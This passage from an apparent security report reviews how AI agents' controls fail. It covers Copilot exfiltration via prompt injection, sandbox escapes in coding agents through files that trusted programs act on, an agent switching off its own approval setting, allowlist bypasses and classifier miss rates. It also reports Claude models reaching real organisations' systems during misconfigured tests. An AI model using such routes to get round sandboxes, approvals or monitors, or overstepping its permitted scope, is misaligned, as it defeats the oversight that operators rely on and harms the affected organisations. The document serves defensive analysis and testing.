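A year later, the security company Varonis found another way to steal data from Copilot, which it named SearchLeak. As The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains, the victim had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contained a search request, which Copilot carried out as if the user had typed it. A safeguard made markup in the answer harmless only after Copilot had finished writing, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived and had already requested the attacker's image. The content security policy allowed requests to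 Bing, and a Bing service fetched the outside address, just as the Teams service had done.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists SearchLeak as fully mitigated and not exploited. Microsoft had said in 2025 that, for each report, it fixes the flaw and looks for variants of it. That search evidently missed at least one other approved site that forwarded requests. An operator who finds one such site should check every other approved site for the same behaviour.

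Accounts differ on how new EchoLeak was. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection causing data theft in a production system. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) considers it an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and another example of the lethal trifecta. His description fits the evidence better, because Aim Labs demonstrated the theft and nobody is known to have carried it out against a real victim.

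### Trusted programs outside the sandbox

A coding agent's sandbox usually lets it write files in the project folder and protects the rest of the computer. In July 2026, the security company Pillar published seven ways around such limits in Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. According to *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), the agent usually wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on that file. The agent seldom had to break the sandbox itself.

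| Product | What went wrong | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A Python extension ran a program file that the agent had replaced | Fixed |
| Cursor | A Git extension obeyed project settings stored under an unexpected name | Fixed |
| Cursor | The editor ran commands from a file that the agent could write | Fixed |
| Antigravity | The editor ran a task that the agent had defined in a file | Severity downgraded by Google |
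| Antigravity | The sandbox allowed everything that it did not specifically forbid | Severity downgraded by Google |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The agent could give orders to Docker, a background service with broad access to the computer | Fixed |
| Codex | A list of safe commands checked only their names | Fixed |

In the first four cases, the designers had treated the project folder as harmless data, although many files in a software project specify what other programs run when they build, test or open it. Those conventions date from when people wrote the files and colleagues reviewed them.

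Cursor could run hooks (commands that a program runs automatically at set moments) from a file in the project without asking the user, according to *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) in the US National Vulnerability Database. The commands ran with the user's access rights whenever the agent finished a turn, so a compromised agent could leave behind a command that would run again later.

Asking "What if a program outside the sandbox reads a file that the agent wrote?" would have exposed this. A tester can have the agent create harmless, marked files of every type that the development tools recognise, then record which programs open them and whether anything runs.

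These cases show a limit of enforcement by the operating system. It covers every process that starts inside the sandbox, but the Python extension was already outside it. NVIDIA therefore recommends putting the whole development environment in the sandbox, including hooks and the servers that provide tools. It also recommends blocking agents from changing configuration files, even with the user's approval, so users would have to edit those files by hand.

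The ban would stop an agent from setting up a project's automatic tests, which many developers would like to delegate. Cohen and colleagues suggest a milder rule that requires explicit approval when an agent creates or changes anything that could run outside the sandbox. They also want software to record whether each file came from the user, the original project or the agent. This would work like taint tracking, with the agent's files treated as untrusted data.

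Both rules require someone to know which files can cause a program to run, and Cursor's history suggests this is difficult. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) describes a flaw that let an agent write Git settings, which Git then acted on automatically outside the sandbox. Cursor fixed this in version 2.5. Pillar later got around rules that protected Git settings by their location, because Git also accepts settings stored elsewhere. Cursor fixed that in version 3.0.0, and fixed the Python flaw in version 3.1.2, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-73217* (2026). There may be other routes to the same kind of failure.

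Google accepted the two Antigravity findings as valid vulnerabilities but disputed their severity, arguing that they were difficult to exploit because an attacker would have to trick the developer or get them to trust a project containing injected instructions. Google did not patch either flaw, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Pillar replies that opening projects from elsewhere is the everyday risk that coding agents create.

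Google's argument is reasonable for a team that works only on its own code and rarely uses outside material. It is weaker for most developers, who regularly download other people's projects and let agents read bug reports from strangers. An operator should therefore base its severity rating on how its own developers work rather than adopt Google's or Pillar's.

### An agent that could change its own approval settings

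GitHub Copilot's agent in the VS Code editor relied on user approval to keep injected instructions from running commands. *GitHub Copilot*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, reported that the agent could turn off approval by editing the project's settings file. An attacker who got instructions into the agent's context could then take over the developer's computer.

The approval step depended on only the user changing the setting that controlled it. The attacker created the misconfiguration, then used it to bypass the control. An analyst whose worksheet asks "What if someone switches approval off?" would probably imagine a careless developer, so "Can the agent switch it off?" is a more revealing question.

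Microsoft released a fix in August 2025. It rated the flaw "Important", with a score of 7.8, and considered exploitation less likely, according to STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025). The attack required some action by the user. Embrace The Red called the result a full compromise of the developer's machine. That describes the damage a successful attack would do, so it is compatible with Microsoft's view that exploitation was less likely.

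The official records would be a poor starting point for a what-if analysis. GCVE, a vulnerability database, classes the flaw as command injection, which doesn't show that the agent could edit its own settings. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists versions of Visual Studio 2022 as affected, but Embrace The Red demonstrated the attack in VS Code, a different editor. A team using VS Code might wrongly conclude from that list that the flaw didn't affect it. The records are useful for finding the fix, but the finder's report is the better source for learning which assumption failed.

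Rapid7's *CVE-2026-50548* describes a flaw in how Cursor's agent chose the folder in which a command would run. The sandbox let the command write to that folder, so an agent that chose a sensitive folder could extend its own permissions. It could also replace part of the sandbox software, and later commands would then run without restrictions. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0. Protecting the settings file would not have been enough to prevent these changes, so the analyst should list every value a control uses to make a decision, including values in the agent's own tool calls, and check who can change each one.

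### Commands that did more than their names suggested

Approving every command is tedious, so coding agents often have an allowlist of commands that can run without the user's approval. Codex's list included a Git command that normally just displays information. Codex checked only the command's name, but Cohen and colleagues found that certain arguments made the command do more than display information. OpenAI fixed the problem in version 0.95.0 and paid a reward for a high-severity bug.

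*Cursor Allowlist Bypass (CVE-2026-22708)*, by danusminimus, reports that Cursor ran some commands without asking for approval even when the user's allowlist was empty. A user who had listed no commands would expect to approve all of them. The commands that Cursor ran were built into the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, and they could change environment variables, which are settings that other programs read when they start. A familiar command might then run an attacker's code. In some of the attacks, the user approved that familiar command first, because its text looked as harmless as usual.

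HAZOP's guide words would have been useful in both cases. "As well as" prompts an analyst to ask whether a command that displays a file could also write one, and "other than" whether a command could start a different program from the one the user expects. Both are ways of asking what else a command could do with different arguments or in a different environment.

The email assistant's recipient allowlist is easier to get right than an allowlist of programs. Barring forwarding by the recipient, an address determines where a message goes, but a program's name reveals very little about what it will do. Cohen and colleagues recommend checking the complete command, including its arguments, the folder it runs in, the configuration it reads and its possible side effects. Someone would have to understand every option of every permitted program and repeat the work after updates, which is manageable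 for a short list of simple programs but probably not for a long one.

NVIDIA argues that operating system limits should make command lists redundant, though the lists may still be useful as a backup if someone misconfigures the sandbox. It also rejects the common option of approving an action once and letting it run many times. The Cursor case shows why, since a command approved before the environment changes may do something different afterwards. Asking for approval each time would not solve this either if the user sees only the text of the command. Starting every command in a clean environment would prevent earlier commands from changing what later ones do in this way.

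### Tools that change after approval

A company may approve an outside tool after reading a description of what it does and perhaps testing it, but Microsoft (2025) warned that the tool can later change and start taking undeclared actions, such as sending data out. The warning describes a type of failure rather than a reported flaw in a particular product, so it is weaker evidence than the other cases.

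When a company approves a tool, it assumes that the tool it examined is the one that will run. The analyst should ask "What if the supplier changes the tool tomorrow?" and work out which parts of it the company would notice changing.

Schneider's hash check on the tool's description only partly addresses this. If a supplier adds hidden instructions to the description, the hash changes and the company can block the tool. But the hash does not cover the tool's code, which determines what the tool does.

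Suppose the email assistant uses an outside translation service whose description is "Translates a message into English". A month after approval, the supplier starts keeping a copy of every message. The description and its hash stay the same, and the translations are still correct, so neither the software nor the employee detects the change. If the supplier instead corrects a spelling mistake in the description, the hash changes and the company has to review a tool that works as before.

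A hash of the code itself would detect more changes, but only if the tool runs on the company's own computers. The company could then stay on one version and review each update before installing it. If the tool runs on the supplier's servers, the company never receives the code and cannot check it. Even a local tool with unchanged code can behave differently if it downloads instructions or data.

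Microsoft recommends allowing only approved packages and using Prompt Shields to analyse prompts and tool interactions. A scanner may catch hostile text in a tool's description or output, but the translation service would send the assistant nothing suspicious. The company using the service can limit the damage by blocking a local tool's network access or keeping confidential messages away from a remote one. These limits still work if the tool changes without anyone noticing.

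### Where the boundary belongs

Most of these controls failed because the designers put a boundary around the model or its process, while software outside the boundary trusted what came out. Cohen and colleagues say that the damage an agent can do extends to everything it can write that the computer later trusts. Pillar's chief executive, Ziv Karliner, makes the same argument in SC Media. He recommends testing the whole system instead of just the model, and repeating relevant tests whenever tools or permissions change substantially.

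| Case | What the controls checked | What trusted the agent's output |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Incoming text, links and image addresses | The browser and a Teams service |
| Pillar's file cases | The agent's own process | Extensions and the editor |
| Copilot's settings | Commands that needed approval | The approval feature, which read its settings from the project |
| Command allowlists | The names of commands | The shell and the programs it started |

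The changed tool doesn't fit this pattern, because the agent trusts something external rather than being trusted by it. An analyst who looks only at the agent's outputs would miss this case.

To apply the idea to the email assistant, the company can list everything the assistant produces and what reads it. A browser displays its answers, other people's calendars receive its invitations, and later sessions read its saved notes. For each output, the analyst asks what the software that reads it will do automatically. For example, a calendar program might open a link to create a preview, even if nobody accepts the invitation.

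Taken literally, the principle would let the boundary expand without limit. A developer who asks an agent for a program will eventually run it, perhaps on a customer's server, so the boundary would have to include that server. NVIDIA excludes this problem from its sandboxing advice and treats manipulated output as the user's responsibility. A practical compromise is to include everything that acts on the agent's output without a person deciding that it should. Output that people choose to run needs separate controls, such as code review.

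### Severity scores and the selection of published cases

Severity scores also depend on how far the scorer judges the damage to extend. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to the record in GCVE (2025). Both scores reflect an attack that was easy, worked remotely and required no action by the user. Only Microsoft's score counts damage beyond the vulnerable component and a small effect on data integrity.

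A flaw's severity label and numerical score can also conflict. Microsoft rated SearchLeak "Critical" on its own scale, but the flaw's numerical score was only 6.5, partly because the victim had to click a link. That click led to the same kind of data theft as in EchoLeak. An operator who fixes flaws strictly in order of score could therefore fix a serious one late.

Published cases are a selected sample, chosen partly by vendors. Microsoft does not consider a prompt injection a vulnerability unless it has a security impact, such as data theft or an unintended action, so an email that only distorts one of Copilot's summaries might never get a CVE number. A vendor can also fix an online service without telling its customers, since they have nothing to install. Microsoft gave SearchLeak a CVE number for transparency, but other companies may not do the same.

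Researchers also influence the sample, because they tend to study popular products and publish the attacks that worked. Aim Security, Varonis and Pillar are security companies, and Pillar uses its findings to promote a product that monitors what happens to files after an agent writes them. The vendors' fixes and the CVE records show that the flaws were real, but nobody can use these cases to estimate how often sandboxes fail. Cursor appears here more than any other product, possibly because it had more flaws, more people examined it, or it published more of what they found.

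There is no evidence that criminals used EchoLeak, SearchLeak or the Copilot settings flaw. This is more reassuring for the first two, because Microsoft runs the service and can search its own records for signs of an attack. Cohen and colleagues point out that on a developer's computer, an agent can write a file that another local program acts on almost immediately, with no network traffic between them and usually no monitoring.

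## Deployed agents: configuration errors, approval habits and incidents

Vulnerability reports show how a control failed in one product, but not how many agents in use have the same weakness. Internet scans come closer to counting one kind of misconfiguration, servers that let strangers use an agent's tools.

### Tool servers open to the internet

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server offers tools, such as one that searches a customer database. The agent connects, requests a list of them and calls the ones it needs. The first version of the standard had no authentication, since it was mainly for servers running on the same computer as the agent. A revision in March 2025 added OAuth, a common way to give one program access to a user's account in another, but a server can still run without it.

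An open MCP server can also expose the system behind it. *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, by the cloud security company Wiz, explains that some servers store a credential for that system, such as a database, and use it for every caller. A stranger's request then reaches the database as an authorised one, so there is no failed login to raise an alarm. Missing access control was also the failure that NVIDIA's testers found most often in agents themselves.

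Estimates of how many exposed servers are open range from 23% to 100%. *Exposing the Unseen* (Goldberg) found 1,862 servers in 2025 and checked 119 by hand. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took 28,715 addresses from two search engines for internet-connected machines, sent each an MCP greeting, and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) ran four scans in July 2026 and tested 414 servers more closely. Wiz doesn't say how many servers it examined.

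| Survey | Servers | What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | 119 | Lists its tools to anyone | 100% |
| Wiz | Not stated | Lists its tools to anyone | About 70% |
| Wiz | Not stated | Returns real data to anyone who calls a tool | About 42% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | Has no authentication | 41% |
| Padilla | 414 | Has no OAuth | 92% |
| Padilla | 464 | Requires no credential to call a tool | 23% |

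The figures differ mostly because the surveys counted different things as "unauthenticated". A well-built server may show its list of tools to anyone but reject calls from strangers, so the first two rows overstate the danger. Padilla's 92%, the work of one independent researcher, includes servers that require a fixed token or an API key instead of OAuth. The one scan that counted servers with no credential requirement at all found 106 out of 464.

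A scan can produce a false positive by mistaking some other service for an MCP server, but this seems to be rare. Zhou and colleagues checked 100 of their servers by hand and found one error. More often, the server is real and open but contains nothing worth protecting. When the team looked at a random selection of open servers, most were tests or demonstrations. One was a company's internal customer system, left open by mistake, with more than 5,000 records. The team doesn't report how many servers were in this selection, so we can't tell from it what share of open servers are dangerous. According to Wiz, about 10% of exposed servers have a sensitive system behind them.

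Excessive permissions are harder to measure from outside. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 exposed services on 28 April 2026 and sorted them by the names of their tools. About 5% (687) appeared to offer control of the machine, for instance by running commands, and 1,056 offered direct access to a database. Censys never called any of the tools, so some may not work or may require a login. It also suspected that one server, which seemed to list a company's API keys, was a decoy for attackers.

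Wiz partly blames old software, because nearly all the servers it found used the 2024 version of the protocol. Censys found that 89% of the servers in its scan used the March 2025 version. A scanner and a server agree on a version when they connect, so the version the scanner offered may have affected either result. A newer version doesn't turn on authentication, so an operator who updates a server still has to check whether strangers can use it.

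Even servers with a login can have serious flaws. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. But they had to leave out 316 others because of strict company access controls, and those may well have been better protected.

The set of servers behind these percentages keeps changing. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers deploy servers without a security review, but many may have been short-lived tests or programs on a developer's laptop. A server that disappears may also return at another address with the same fault.

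The scans also miss every server inside a company's network, so the email assistant's operator can't use them to estimate its own risk. The operator can run the same check on its own servers by trying to connect without a credential, first from the internet and then from an ordinary employee's computer. Outsiders already scan for AI model servers. SANS Internet Storm Center describes scanners that repeatedly requested two addresses these servers usually use from a machine that wasn't running one.

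### What an approval rate measures

The largest source of data on human approval is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

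A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve carelessly, because most requests are harmless. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and five are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them, and someone who never reads anything would approve 100%. A user who approves 97% refuses 30 requests, but the rate doesn't show whether the five dangerous ones are among them.

Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. This suggests that they read plans more closely than commands. But a user may reject a plan because they would rather solve the problem another way, which has little to do with security.

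The approval rate also leaves out users who have stopped the requests from appearing. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Approval fatigue can therefore lead to misconfiguration if users tired of requests turn the control off.

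### Catching a planted command

To find out how well people review permission requests, a researcher has to know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were joining a general coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

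The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. By comparison, Aljumaily and colleagues assumed that a fresh reviewer would catch 90%. The decline supports the argument in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Part of the decline could come from who reached 50 requests, since people who click quickly get there sooner. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but 90% would be a reasonable assumption about ordinary users only if the testers were very unrepresentative.

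Other research suggests why people miss so much. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the request hadn't given the user enough information, for example by showing an ordinary command that ran a script but not what the script would do. Some reports belong to both groups. Because all 290 reports were about damage, they can't show how often automatic approval leads to it.

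According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in released products show only a raw command on a single line. A more useful request would describe the action's effect. The email assistant could show the recipient's full address, the name of the attached file, and a note that the address came from an outside message. More text doesn't always help, though, because it makes each request take longer to read. The company would have to plant test requests, as in the Anthropic study, to find out whether its employees catch more of them with the new design.

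### Experience and interruption

Anthropic also found that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than less experienced users, but also interrupt the agent more often. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's study that oversight changes form with experience instead of disappearing.

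This is a plausible reading, and someone who watches an agent work may understand more than someone who approves single commands. But interruption has an obvious weakness as a security control, because the action may already have happened. This matters less for a bad edit, which a programmer can usually undo, than for a profit forecast that has already left the company. The figures also don't separate interruptions for safety from interruptions for poor work.

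Automatic approval isn't always a sign of growing trust. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026) notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some users may simply have taken a while to set it up the way they wanted.

### A classifier as the reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to make most of these decisions. Read-only actions and edits inside the project folder go ahead without a check. For anything riskier, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. Text on an attacker's web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and a compromised agent can't use its explanations to influence the decision.

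In Anthropic's tests in March, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's permission.

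In the later study with human testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. Adding a human reviewer behind the classifier would therefore have helped very little in this experiment, although a more attentive reviewer might help more.

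Anthropic published the August results to justify making auto mode the default, so outside researchers should repeat them. In an earlier post, Anthropic was more cautious, saying that auto mode is arguably worse than carefully approving every action and should not replace careful review of important systems. Both posts can be right, because the earlier one compares the classifier with a careful reviewer and the August one compares it with a typical reviewer.

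Alternatively, an agent can run actions automatically inside a sandbox and ask the user to approve only those that would reach outside it. Anthropic found that this cut approval requests in Claude Code by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. The user then depends on the sandbox being configured correctly, and is less likely to be watching if it has a gap.

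### Prompt injections on public web pages

Researchers can also observe some of what attackers do, because anyone can read instructions placed on public web pages. In April 2026, Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots each contain 2 to 3 billion pages. Google first used software to select pages containing phrases typical of prompt injection. It then used its Gemini model to check whether the text was out of place on its page, and people reviewed the results. The later steps were needed because most of the pages selected by phrase alone were articles and research about prompt injection.

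Most of the genuine cases were harmless or self-interested. Some were pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone. Others gave instructions for summarising the site, promoted a business or tried to keep AI agents away. A small number aimed to steal data, and a few aimed to delete files. Google considered the malicious attempts crude and saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025. Many looked like experiments by individual site owners.

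The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google takes this as a sign of growing interest and expects more attacks, and more sophisticated ones. It doesn't publish the number of cases, so the increase may be only a few pages.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, ran a similar search of about half of one Common Crawl snapshot and did publish their counts. They searched 1.2 billion pages, found 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 of them as injections, on 9,676 pages. That is about eight pages per million, so an agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would come across an affected page roughly every four months. All of these pages were on 285 hosts, so an agent's actual chances depend heavily on which sites it visits. Site operators had placed about four-fifths of the injections on their own sites.

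The team also asked 13 models to summarise pages containing injections. The models followed the injected instructions in at most 8% of trials when they received plain text, and in about 1% or fewer when they received a version that kept the page's structure. These trials tested summarisation, so they don't show how often an agent would carry out a harmful tool call.

Both searches are poorly suited to finding skilled attackers. They started from known phrases, but many of the messages that evaded detectors in the experiments by Nasr and colleagues read like ordinary office instructions. Google's search also left out most social media and anything behind a login, and neither search could find an email sent to a single company. Google's finding of low sophistication is good evidence about injections that are easy to recognise. It gives an operator a reason to keep a scanner for crude attacks,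 but not to skip the question about adaptation.

### Test environments with an open connection

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests, because a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. It reported three incidents on 30 July and later found a fourth, all in tests built by the same outside partner.

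Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. The models were also running without some of their usual safeguards because the tests were meant to measure what they could do, so there was little else to stop them when the isolation failed.

According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives, the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The fourth incident dated from January but was not discovered until August. Anthropic later explained that its first search, which covered about 141,000 test records, had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. The company had first needed a complete list of the tests that could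 reach the internet, which it did not have. A wider search of 481 million records found no further incidents of similar severity.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to follow the same practices it follows when working with unreleased models that have reduced safeguards. By default, a test environment may connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the environment. Testers must verify this configuration before every evaluation. Trying to open an ordinary web page from inside the environment would have revealed the fault immediately.

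The tester should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Comparing settings would not have found the bypass in OpenAI's case, where models escaped from a sealed sandbox through an unknown flaw.

Testers should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because an agent that can't finish its task is more likely to look for a way outside the permitted area. Every prompt should state which systems are in scope. Anthropic recommends writing the limits as instructions, such as telling the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no internet access. The instruction still applies if a configuration error gives the model internet access, but a false statement that it has none may lead it to conclude that real systems are simulated.

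Finally, a monitor given the test's scope should watch each test as it runs, end it if the model goes outside that scope, and alert a person. Anthropic's own monitor can block an action before it happens. The company reports that its new monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, and that the classifiers in auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. However, Anthropic built the new monitors after studying these incidents, so their result is weaker evidence of how well they would catch future ones.

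An alarm also helps only if people act on it. In April, Anthropic reviewed its training environments and temporarily removed more than 10% of them because of broken tasks, misconfiguration and other faults. Automated checks had flagged some of the faulty environments earlier, but reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms. This resembles the problem with permission requests, except that here the careless response left faulty environments in use.

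### Checking the configuration

An operator can look for misconfiguration without needing a skilled attacker. The following checks use the email assistant as an example but apply to any agent with controls outside the model.

1. Attempt actions that the controls must refuse. A script can use the assistant's own credentials, on the machine where it normally runs, to send a dummy file to an unlisted test address. The control passes if nothing arrives and the log records the refusal. The script should also send a permitted message, because a broken mail connection would otherwise look like a perfect control. On a tool server, the tester should call a harmless tool without a credential, since a server that shows its list of tools may still refuse to run them.

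2. Compare the live settings with the intended ones. The tester should read the settings from the running system and cover every route through it, because a control can work on one route and be missing from another. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes safeguards that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 but that did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. The comparison should also include rules that users have added. Auto mode ignores users' broadest permission rules, but Anthropic admits that its list of such rules will always be incomplete. An operator with a small number of legitimate rules can avoid this problem by listing those and rejecting everything else.

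3. Make sure that errors lead to refusal. The tester can stop each control, delay its answer or delete one of its rules, then request an action that needs its approval. Auto mode stops after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and asks the user what to do. If no user is present, it ends the process. Some alarms don't stop anything: when auto mode's scanner detects a possible injection, it adds a warning and the agent continues. The operator therefore has to find out which alarms block an action and which only report it. Refusing by default has a cost, since mail will pile up whenever the scanner fails. Someone should get an alert and know how to restart it, or employees will be tempted to switch the scanner off.

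4. Repeat the checks after every change to the model, tools, permissions or software, and on a regular schedule as well. Settings can drift without any update. Among Claude Code's command-line users, the share with a rule that let shell commands run without approval was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, so an annual review would miss a great deal. The forbidden test message takes seconds to send, and the company could run it automatically each morning and keep the assistant's sending function off until the test passes.
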